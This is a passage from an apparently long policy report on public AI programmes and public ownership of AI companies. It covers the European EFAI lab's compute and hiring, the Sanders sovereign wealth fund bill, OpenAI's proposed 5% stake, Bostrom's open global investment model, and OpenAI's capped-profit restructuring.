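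The founders want EFAI to be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form the EU created in 2022 for digital projects that at least three member states run together. The member states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much companies contribute. The Commission can veto decisions about work that central EU programmes pay for. It has promised to speed up the approvals EFAI needs.

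These rules would stop AMD or Schwarz Digits from outvoting the governments, but the companies could still have influence. AMD sells chips to European supercomputing centres, and Schwarz Digits is bidding to build a gigafactory. Both would benefit if the laboratory designed its software around their products or became a regular customer. EFAI could limit their influence by publishing its contracts and choosing suppliers through open competition.

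A non-profit laboratory has no shareholders to pay, and EFAI's promise of open science should let people outside the seven countries use much of its work. But its founders also want it to produce a new generation of European start-ups, which will have shareholders. If a researcher spent five years developing a method on publicly funded computers and then founded a company on it, most of the profit could go to a few investors. The laboratory could keep a small stake in such companies for the public, as many universities do.

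EFAI plans to look beyond large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. This makes sense for a late starter with little money, because copying the leading firms would probably leave it permanently behind. The risk is that language models continue to improve quickly and no rival approach catches up.

The claim that venture capitalists will not fund such research is also doubtful. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. AMI Labs, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun founded in Paris to develop alternatives to language models, raised about $1 billion in early 2026. Both founders are famous, so lesser-known researchers may still struggle to raise money for similar work. The better argument for EFAI is that it could publish its findings, whereas investors usually want firms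 to keep theirs secret.

EFAI should start work in the second quarter of 2027. An EU envoy says Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). If the envoy is right, EFAI will have been working for between five months and just over a year when that time runs out. A new laboratory could not overtake OpenAI that quickly, so EFAI makes more sense as a long-term investment than as Europe's way to catch up now.

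Its founders have begun to recruit well-known scientists. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names Piotr Sankowski, the head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, as a member of its advisory committee. IDEAS is also a partner in another new project, the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, which has research centres in 17 countries. Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026) reports that the laboratory won a Commission competition in November to pilot a "virtual institute". The two projects could share ideas but will also compete for some of the same people.

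### What 100 million GPU-hours would buy

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so EFAI's planned allowance equals

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips running without a break.

Those chips would use about 15 to 25 megawatts, depending on the model. New Carlisle's hardware can draw roughly 40 to 70 times as much. Power is only a rough measure of computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt, but it allows comparisons between sites with different makes of chip.

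The allowance is generous by academic standards. Training the larger Apertus model took roughly 9 million GPU-hours, so EFAI could do 11 such runs a year. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 350 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. That would use EFAI's whole allowance for three and a half years, leaving none for experiments. If the governments provided chips five times as fast, the same run would use a little over eight months of the allowance. The age of the chips will therefore matter as much as the number of hours, and the governments will probably offer a mixture of old and new machines.

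A large training run also needs its computing hours concentrated, with thousands of chips working together in one building for weeks. A thousand chips in Finland and another thousand in Italy would be fine for separate experiments, but much less useful for training one big model.

### A CERN for AI and OpenAI's bills

Petropoulos and colleagues propose a three-year budget of €30–35 billion for a CERN for AI, about 30 times EFAI's initial funding. That is huge for a European research project but modest compared with the leading firms' costs.

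OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its costs were therefore about $20.9 billion. The CERN for AI would have $34.5–40 billion over three years if a euro is worth $1.15, or around $3 billion a quarter. OpenAI spent six or seven times as much.

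EFAI's resources are much smaller. If its €1 billion has to last five years and its computing time is worth $250 million a year, it would have about $480 million a year, which OpenAI spends in just over two days.

These comparisons exaggerate the gap, because OpenAI also pays to answer hundreds of millions of people's questions and to sell its products, and a public research laboratory could avoid most of those costs. But Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent more of its 2024 compute budget on research and training than on serving customers. Even if only half of OpenAI's costs in the third quarter of 2026 were for research, that half would be more than three times what the CERN for AI would spend in a quarter.

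The gap may also keep growing while governments negotiate. OpenAI's annual compute budget has roughly tripled since Petropoulos and colleagues published their plan in 2025.

### Pay and hiring

The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at about $197,000 a year. OpenAI reportedly gave its employees an average of $1.5 million each in shares in 2025, on top of their salaries. Meta offered a few leading researchers packages worth more than $100 million that year.

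National laboratories and universities can pay more than the civil service, but they cannot match such offers. If EFAI spent €100 million a year on research staff, it could employ 200 people at €500,000 each, which would be excellent pay for a European scientist, or fewer than 80 at $1.5 million each.

Public laboratories are often near private ones. In late 2024, OpenAI opened an office in Zurich, where ETH is based, with three researchers hired from Google DeepMind. Meta hired all three within a year. Several members of the Falcon team left to found Adaptive ML, a start-up in Paris.

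Slow recruitment makes the problem worse. The average American federal agency takes about 100 days to fill a job, while a firm can make an offer within a week or two. EuroHPC has had similar trouble in Europe.

Some public bodies have found ways around these difficulties. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has more than 100 technical staff and has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It advertises research salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for a British civil servant but much less than these hires could earn at a leading lab. Interesting work and a public purpose clearly attract some of them. The institute also has access to the firms' unreleased models, which few other employers can offer.

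MBZUAI opened research offices in Silicon Valley and Paris instead of asking everyone to move to Abu Dhabi. In December 2025 the US government launched the Tech Force, which aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Short terms suit people who want to return to industry, but they would be awkward for an AGI project. A researcher who hoped to work for OpenAI next year might be reluctant to delay one of its models, and would leave knowing the project's secrets.

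The Chinese firm DeepSeek offers another reason to think pay may be less decisive than it looks. It built its V3 model in 2024 largely with young graduates of Chinese universities. By the rule of thumb above, V3 took about half as much training compute as Apertus (for models of its type, the rule counts only the parameters active at one time, here 37 billion), yet it came out nine months earlier and was much more capable. DeepSeek's compute count excludes earlier experiments, and OpenAI has accused the firm of training on its models' answers, which a public laboratory could hardly do. Even so, the size of the difference suggests that a skilled, focused team can make up for a good deal of missing compute.

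### Buying the machines

Public bodies have to advertise large purchases, compare bids by published rules and handle challenges from losing bidders. LUMI-AI, a new European supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, shows how long this can take. *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal* (Hart, 2026) reports that the tender opened in May 2025 and the parties signed the contract on 31 August 2026. The machine should be running by the second half of 2027, more than two years after the tender opened.

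Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, the largest run would have become roughly six or seven times bigger during the 15 months between tender and contract. Officials can reduce this effect by specifying chips that do not exist yet. LUMI-AI will use a new AMD chip and should have ten times the AI capacity of the existing LUMI machine.

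xAI moved much faster with its Colossus data centre in Memphis. In 2024 it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips there in 122 days. It saved time by moving into an empty factory, and it ran gas turbines on the site before it had permits for them, which angered people who lived nearby. A government could change its purchasing rules for an urgent project, but it would be wrong to treat the whole delay as waste. Some of the rules protect taxpayers from corrupt deals and neighbours from pollution.

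Public buyers also tend to have several aims. The French state-owned company Bull will build the LUMI-AI supercomputer, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, reports that the machine will use European cooling and networking equipment. Supporting European suppliers may be good policy, but an official who only wanted the most computing power as soon as possible might have chosen differently. EuroHPC and six countries are sharing the cost, and those countries will presumably also want their own researchers to get time on the machine, which leaves less for any single large model.

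### Money, people or aims?

Public programmes currently trail the leading firms mostly because they have different aims. Apertus was meant to be transparent, OpenEuroLLM to serve neglected languages, and the Genesis Mission to help scientists. None of these goals requires the world's most capable model. EU politicians have become more explicit about this. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to benefit most from it. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when the EU described European AI as essential to its independence.

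The EU's spending fits her view. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 member states launched a programme worth over €10 billion for AI in industry in the same month. Together with the gigafactories, this brings planned public and private spending to more than €40 billion, which is above the proposed budget for a CERN for AI. Some of the money may never arrive, and the gigafactories' private investors might not want to fund a public laboratory. But European governments are evidently willing to organise spending on this scale, and so far they have preferred to spread it across many companies and countries.

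Aims and money are hard to separate, however, since governments may say they do not need frontier AI partly because they think they cannot afford it. The UAE is the best test, because it has plenty of money and once came close to the frontier. It chose to invest in the American industry instead of building a much larger Falcon model, which suggests that even a rich state may see better uses for its money than competing directly with OpenAI.

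A government that changed its aims would first need much more money. EFAI would need roughly 170 times its planned resources to match OpenAI's spending, and clever hiring is unlikely to make up the whole difference. The United States and China could afford to spend that much, and so could the EU if its members acted together. They would then have to recruit people who know how to train frontier models, almost all of whom work for a handful of firms. High pay would help only up to a point, since many of these people already have more money than they need.

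South Korea has set an unusually ambitious target and is relying on private companies to reach it. In August 2025 its government picked five teams, including ones from LG and SK Telecom, to develop models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The government gives the teams chips and data, tests their models and drops the weakest teams. In January 2026 it eliminated two, including the internet company Naver, whose model reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen. This contest avoids the difficulty of building a public laboratory from nothing, because the firms already have researchers, but it leaves the government paying for models that private companies own.

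## How would the public share in the gains?

A government that wanted more for its money than South Korea will get could build the models itself and decide how to distribute the benefits, or let firms build them and take shares in those firms for the public. American politicians have mostly discussed taking shares, perhaps because AI companies are already worth trillions of dollars while public programmes have produced little to distribute.

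### What a public programme could give away

The owner of a frontier model could let people use it free or at cost, publish its weights, or sell access and send the profit to the treasury. It could also reserve some benefits for other countries. These options involve trade-offs. Suppose a US programme spent $20 billion a year on serving customers who would pay $60 billion. If it charged only what the service cost, its users would save $40 billion. If it charged the full price, the treasury would get that $40 billion, or about $117 for each of roughly 343 million US residents, but schools and clinics that could have paid the lower price might be unable to afford it.

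Low prices could be worth more to the public than profits. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, while consumers got most of the rest through better and cheaper products. An AI developer with a monopoly could probably keep much more.

Free access would mainly benefit the heaviest users. A programmer who runs AI agents all day might use thousands of times as much compute as a pensioner who occasionally asks for a recipe. The programme could instead give everyone the same allowance of compute. Sam Altman similarly suggested in 2024 that people could each get a share of a future model's compute to use, sell or donate. But the more than 2 billion people without internet access would benefit only indirectly, for example through a clinic that used the model.

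If the programme published the model's weights, people in every country could download them, and no later government could take them back. However, few clinics or schools could afford the chips to run a frontier model. Many would pay a cloud company to run it for them. That company would keep some of the gain, and the programme would earn nothing.

If profits go to the treasury, the legislature decides who benefits, and it could spend the money on hospitals or on tax cuts for the rich. Foreigners would be in an even weaker position, because a national programme would have a reason to charge them full price and spend the profit at home. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would reserve 10% of its shares for non-members, but a national programme would need a law or treaty to guarantee foreigners any benefit.

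There may be no profits to share for some time. Fortune reports that OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 in internal documents, and OpenAI lost most of that amount in the third quarter alone. A public laboratory with the same costs and prices would have needed a subsidy. It could still have given people cheap access, but would have had no profits to distribute.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI. These include companies that run AI data centres, make hardware for them, build advanced robots, or develop or sell models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a level that GPT-4 passed in 2023. The bill would cover Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, but also a company that sold $250 million of networking equipment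 to data centres, even though such a company has hardly any influence over AGI.

A company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would have to give up half its shares. Many growing companies would try hard to stay below the threshold.

The companies would pay the tax in new shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that opposes the bill, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Someone who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. The company would have to do this for every class of share, so a founder whose special shares carried 60% of the votes would be left with 30%. A company that handed over too few shares would owe 60% instead of 50%.

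Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but companies would have to give the Treasury a matching share for each one they issued later. Suppose a company worth $100 billion raises another $10 billion from investors, who get about 9.1% of the enlarged company in return. The public's share has to stay at 50%, so the whole 9.1% comes from the existing private owners, whose share falls from 50% to 40.9%. Without this rule, the public's share would shrink too, and those owners would keep 45.5%. The rule would also apply to shares given to employees. AI labs raise money often and pay researchers partly in shares, so it would cost them a great deal.

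The bill would require companies such as Google and Amazon to separate their AI businesses from everything else within 90 days. AT&T took almost two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in January 1982. The bill also seems to bar Microsoft from keeping its stake in OpenAI, which is about 27% according to Forkast, a trade news site.

The companies would certainly sue. The government owes no compensation for an ordinary tax, but the companies would argue that taking half of a company is a seizure of property, which the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay for.

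### Seven commissioners and their votes

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose its seven members from seven lists, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. The Senate majority leader would write four of the lists and the Speaker of the House three, so one party could write all seven, though Sanders describes them as bipartisan. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party, but the others could be independents who usually agreed with it.

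The commission would put as many representatives on each company's board as its votes allowed. Half the votes is enough to block any proposal that needs a majority, and usually enough to pass one, because the other shareholders seldom all vote the same way. The representatives would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interests, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

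These powers would give the public much more say than most shareholders have. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders wants the public to be able "to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. If the commissioners thought a model was unsafe, they could try to stop its release without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

American Action Forum objects that the government would have representatives with the same goals on the boards of competing companies. American law generally forbids one person to be a director of two competitors, because the companies might stop competing. The bill bans the commission from coordinating how rival companies compete, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. The ban could also stop the commission from reducing the pressure on companies to hurry. If the commission told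 OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models together, a court might find that it had coordinated their competition.

Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* made the commission much less likely to be independent. The bill would let a president dismiss commissioners only for cause, but after the ruling a president could probably dismiss all seven at will. The replacements would still have to come from the congressional lists, but that would do little to constrain a president whose party controlled Congress.

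### A thousand dollars each

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says that a 5% payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The division is correct:

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 343 million people ≈ $1,020 each.

However, payments of $1,000 would leave only about $7 billion a year for everything else, before the fund's running costs. That is about nine hours of federal spending. Under the bill, the fund is also meant to help pay for health care, education, housing and a healthy environment, but it would have to double in value to provide another $350 billion for them. Sanders presents these as benefits that could come later if AI companies keep growing.

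Congress would also have to approve the payments every year. Alaska, which invests oil money in a public wealth fund, has had trouble with a similar arrangement. Since 2016, its politicians have set the annual dividend instead of following the formula in state law. The dividend was $3,284 per person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

The source of the $350 billion is also unclear. According to Roll Call, Sanders expects companies to pay it as dividends, though he admits that many AI firms are not profitable. Because the fund would own half of each company and other shareholders would get the same dividend per share, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. Technology companies often pay dividends of less than 1% of their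 value. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $204 per person.

The fund could raise more by selling shares, but Roll Call reports that it would not be allowed to. The bill's wording is a little looser, saying only that no payment can require a sale. If the fund kept all its shares, it could not spread its risk. Alaska's fund owns bonds, property and shares in many industries, whereas Sanders's would hold only shares in AI companies. His office points out that the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but families who had come to rely on the payments would lose money.

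The $7 trillion estimate also assumes that the law would not reduce share prices, but investors would probably pay less for companies whose directors could put other goals above profit.

### Trump's interest and OpenAI's 5%

President Trump also likes the idea of public stakes in AI companies, but Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes this to an interest in profit rather than to populism. In August 2025 his administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel's share price had roughly quadrupled by early June 2026, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. The Cato Institute counted federal stakes in about 20 companies. Most of these stakes are small, since Intel accounts for most of the $10 billion reported in CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*.

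In June Trump said he would meet AI companies to discuss giving Americans "pieces" of the industry. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for this existed.

OpenAI, which had recommended a public wealth fund in April, made a more specific proposal. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) describes a plan under which leading American AI companies would each put 5% of their shares into a government fund modelled on Alaska's. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation. The plan would probably need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether other AI companies supported it. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) adds that the shares might go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts the government set up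 for American children.

The table compares what the plans would pay. It uses Sanders's estimate that a 50% stake in the companies his bill covers is worth $7 trillion, which would make a 5% stake worth $700 billion.

| Plan | Value of the public's shares | Yearly payment per US resident if dividends are 5% of value | If dividends are 1% of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone gives 5% | $42.6 billion | $6 | $1 |
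| Every company covered by the Sanders bill gives 5% | $700 billion | $102 | $20 |
| Sanders's 50% | $7 trillion | $1,020 | $204 |

OpenAI's plan would also give the public little say. Forkast reports that the plan would copy the Intel deal, in which the government is a passive investor. Even ordinary voting shares would not help much, because the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI through "Class N" stock. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), this stock gives the foundation almost complete power over who sits on the board and sole authority over safety decisions. Sanders's bill would give the public half of the Class N stock as well, but it has no rule for resolving disagreements between the foundation and the commission.

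LPE Project, a network of mostly left-wing legal scholars, says that Altman agreed with Sanders in principle on public ownership but not on the 50% figure, and that Altman and Trump then favoured a voluntary scheme. It warns that such a scheme could take over the idea of public ownership and weaken it. A firm that volunteers its shares can set the terms, including whether the shares carry votes, but a voluntary gift is much less likely to end up in court.

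Neither plan had become law by early December 2026. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) records that the Senate sent Sanders's bill to its Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely while Republicans control them. According to Axios, talks on OpenAI's proposal were still "very preliminary" in July, and no agreement seems to have followed. The government's existing stakes may also become harder to defend. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that market strategists saw a growing risk of challenges in Congress and the courts after the November elections.

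### When the regulator owns shares

Axios points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of the company's models. NBC Palm Springs reports that the White House had recently asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners, and that export controls had held up some of Anthropic's models. If such a restriction reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, a government with 5% of the shares would lose about $4.3 billion, and one with 50% would lose $42.6 billion.

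The government already has some interest in AI companies' success, because it takes 21% of their taxable profits. But a company that makes no profit pays little of this tax, while its share price can fall within minutes of a regulator's announcement. If the fund sent voters an annual cheque, they would notice the loss too, and politicians would have another reason not to delay a profitable model.

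If OpenAI alone gave the government shares, officials could profit by delaying Anthropic's models and approving OpenAI's. Equal stakes in every large company would remove most of this temptation, but they would also give the government a reason to protect those companies against start-ups, universities and free open-weight models. American Action Forum expects companies to use government directors on their boards to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. A company might think gentler regulation was well worth 5% of its shares.

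Non-voting shares would stop officials from running the company but would still leave them with a financial interest in its success. Voting shares carry the same conflict of interest but at least let the public use its stake to demand more safety work.

Governments can reduce the conflict by having different officials manage the shares and write the rules. Norway owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but one ministry holds the shares and another oversees the oil industry. This separation would be harder in the United States after *Trump v. Slaughter*, since the president can probably dismiss both the regulators and the fund's managers. A diversified fund would help more. If AI companies made up a tenth of its assets, a 10% fall in their value would reduce the fund's value by only 1%.

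Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to rescue AI companies, but a future Congress could still rescue them with other money, and would be more tempted to if every American owned part of them.

### Selling shares to the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies, probably American, develop AGI and that people and governments everywhere be able to buy their shares. A single country might be allowed to own up to 20%. The US would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell.

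To make these promises more believable, the companies would put some data centres abroad. Foreign governments might also hold cryptographic keys for sending signals that the American data centres need to keep running. If enough of them, for example two-thirds, thought the US had broken its promises, they could stop sending the signals and the machines would shut down.

Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and does not hold it with great conviction. He mainly wants people to compare it with state projects before they choose one. He gives several reasons for preferring it:

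- Courts and companies have long experience with property rights and company law, whereas a new international body would be untested.
- It could start immediately and would not need huge sums from governments.
- Influential people in many countries would own shares, so they would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.
- China and other rivals could profit from an American AGI and vote on some of its decisions, which might make them a little less determined to race or sabotage it.
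- The company and the government would each limit the other's power.

Bostrom also argues that a national project would be less fair than his model. Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population, so a US project would exclude the other 95.8%. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. It would be about 0.96 for a national project in which all Americans had equal shares and foreigners had none. He estimates that it is 0.90–0.92 for world share ownership, which would make his model slightly more equal.

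How widely the gains would be shared depends on the measure. Bostrom notes that the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and they probably own more than half of its corporate shares. In his imagined national project, no 1% of the world's people could receive more than 24% of the gains (1 ÷ 4.2). His model includes more countries, but the national project would give much less to the very rich and more to poor Americans.

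A national project could also close the gap by giving away about 5% of the gains. If Americans divided a fraction *f* of the gains equally among everyone else and kept the rest, the Gini coefficient would be 0.958 − *f*. At 5%, that is about 0.91, the middle of Bostrom's range.

Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model, but he thinks the realistic alternatives, a private company or an American state project, would give them even less. Governments, charities and pension funds could buy shares for people who cannot afford them. Governments would also tax the profits and could spend the money on their citizens. The directors of an unpopular AGI company might also provide some models free or at cost to reduce public anger.

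But buying shares is different from receiving a share of the gains. Someone who pays $1,000 for shares in OpenAI gets something worth $1,000, and does better than other investors only if OpenAI does better than the market expects. People who bought early, when few expected AGI, will already have made much of the profit. Sanders's fund would give people shares without asking them to pay.

Votes could be distributed even less equally than profits. Bostrom illustrates his model with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held bottom-class shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would rather spread votes widely and says the numbers are only an illustration, but founders have often insisted on shares with extra votes.

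One of the model's main attractions is that politicians and other powerful people who own shares will oppose a seizure. This creates another weakness, because they may also oppose safety rules that reduce profits. A public wealth fund has the same conflict of interest, but here the profits would go to the legislators themselves.

Bostrom thinks China might still build its own AGI under his model if it feared that the US would stop selling it the best models. If development moved too fast for ordinary regulation, he suggests that officials might need to work inside the company, or that the government and company might become partners. His model would then look more like the state projects it was meant to replace, and foreign shareholders would have more reason to worry.

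Bostrom's model and the Sanders bill would be very hard to combine. Sanders would take half of each company, while Bostrom wants the US to promise never to do this. That promise would protect a pensioner in Brazil who had bought shares, but it would also stop future American voters from claiming a larger share if AI made a few people enormously rich.

### How the plans do on the four tests

| Test | Public programme | Sanders's fund | OpenAI's 5% plan | Open Global Investment |
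|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the gains? | Whoever the law names | Americans, equally, if companies pay dividends | Americans, but very little each | Investors anywhere, in proportion to their shares |
| Who can use the systems? | Anyone, if it offers free or cheap access | Customers, though the commission could push for lower prices | Customers | Customers |
| Who has a say? | Voters, indirectly | Voters, even more indirectly, through the president and commission | Hardly anyone new | Shareholders, mostly large ones |
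| Who bears the harm? | Everyone, including foreigners with no vote | The same people, though Americans get some money | The same people | The same people, but foreigners can buy a small say |

A public programme is the only one of these options that could provide broad access without persuading private shareholders. It could also share money with foreigners, whereas Sanders's bill would pay only Americans. But a programme has to build a good model before it can share anything, and public programmes are far behind. Owning shares in existing companies would give the public an immediate claim on frontier AI.

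None of the share plans directs money to the people AI harms most. An American translator who lost a $60,000 job would get the same $1,000 from Sanders's fund as a surgeon whose income had doubled. The fund might grow as AI replaced more workers, because the companies' profits would probably rise. But the commission would also have to promote worker welfare, so it might vote against the automation that funded the payments.

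A bill in the House of Representatives, sponsored by Greg Casar and others, would tax large AI companies and automatically raise the rate if unemployment increased (Osmonbekov, 2026). The money would fund jobs in areas such as housing construction. A tax on sales can raise money from a company that makes no profit and pays no dividends, but it would give the public no say over what the company built.

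People outside the United States would have to rely mostly on their own governments under any of the American plans. OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares publicly, which would let other countries buy in without waiting for a treaty. Norway could do this easily, since its oil fund is worth about $350,000 for each Norwegian. Ethiopia has about 130 million people, and buying $100 of shares for each of them would cost roughly as much as its government spends in a year.

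## How do capped-profit companies and not-for-profit labs compare?

Some AI labs have voluntarily limited what their investors can earn or decide. OpenAI began as a not-for-profit lab and became a capped-profit company in 2019. In 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's history is the best available test of whether such limits last once a lab needs a lot of capital.

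### A charity that needed billions

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other Silicon Valley figures launched OpenAI as a non-profit in late 2015. Vice later described it as starting with $1 billion in seed funding, but most of that was only pledged. OpenAI says it received about $130 million in total donations. Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

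Donations to OpenAI were enough to fund a good research laboratory and pay high salaries, including more than $1.9 million for its chief scientist in 2016. But by 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for compute, and few donors give that much. At OpenAI's 2026 rate of spending, all the donations together would pay for less than one day of compute.

### How the profit cap worked

In March 2019 the non-profit set up OpenAI LP, a company that it controlled and that investors could buy stakes in. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and negotiated the caps individually. Returns above an investor's cap would go to the non-profit. Only a minority of directors could own stakes in the company, and only those without stakes could vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

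TechCrunch gave the example of someone who invested $10 million, whose cap would apply only after the investment had returned $1 billion. In general, an investor received the smaller of two amounts:

payout = min(investor's share × total paid to all owners, 100 × money invested)

Suppose the $10 million bought 1% of a company worth $1 billion, and the company never issued more shares.

| Total the company pays its owners | 1% of that | Investor receives | Excess for the non-profit |
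|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $300 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The cap has no effect until the company has paid out 100 times its original value. In 2019 only about a hundred companies in the world were worth $100 billion. Growing companies also issue new shares, which raises the threshold. If later share issues cut the investor's stake to 0.5%, the non-profit would get nothing from that stake until the company had paid out $200 billion.

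Later investors accepted lower caps. Press reports in 2023 put Microsoft's at about $92 billion in profit, roughly seven times the $13 billion it invested. Even a cap at that level does little to share the profits of an ordinarily successful company. OpenAI designed the cap for a world in which AGI made one company extremely rich.

The cap was also easy to change, because it existed only in contracts between OpenAI and its investors. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would become about 620 times after ten years. Even an investment with an excellent return would never reach the cap if it grew by less than 20% a year.

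The earliest investors could eventually have reached the original cap. Suppose one of them bought in when OpenAI was worth $2 billion and later share issues halved the stake. At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, five months after OpenAI abolished the cap, the stake would have been worth about 213 times its cost, more than double the original limit.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

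On 17 November 2023, the non-profit's directors used their legal power to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Many employees stood to lose money because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

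Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) notes that an independent review attributed his removal to a breakdown in trust, not a disagreement over AI safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous model. But it suggests that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff, the investors and the main supplier of compute all oppose the dismissal.

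### What replaced the cap

By 2024 investors wanted the cap removed. Those who invested $6.6 billion that October could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could cut its 2025 investment by at least $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

OpenAI's first plan would also have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because they supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after both officials intervened. They accepted the new version in October 2025.

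The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives Microsoft's share as roughly 27%, with the other 47% held by employees and other investors. All now own ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The Foundation will also get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year.

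Whether this was a good exchange for the non-profit depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps on all investors and employees had added up to $250 billion.

| Total paid to OpenAI's owners over time | Non-profit's part under the caps | Non-profit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $250 billion | Nothing | $65 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
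| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The two arrangements are worth the same to the non-profit at about $338 billion. It does better with shares below that figure and would have done better with the caps above it, although the extra shares would narrow the gap at the very top. The non-profit gained some protection in case OpenAI is only modestly successful, but gave up most of its claim on the extreme success for which OpenAI had invented the cap.

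The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the harshest version of this criticism in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He argues that the non-profit had held most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits and got only 26% of the company in return. "Theft" seems too strong, because investors might not have funded OpenAI's growth under the old terms, and the caps would then have yielded less for the non-profit. Delaware also hired its own financial adviser to examine the deal. But California's agreement relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that the price was fair to the non-profit.

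### The attorneys general's conditions

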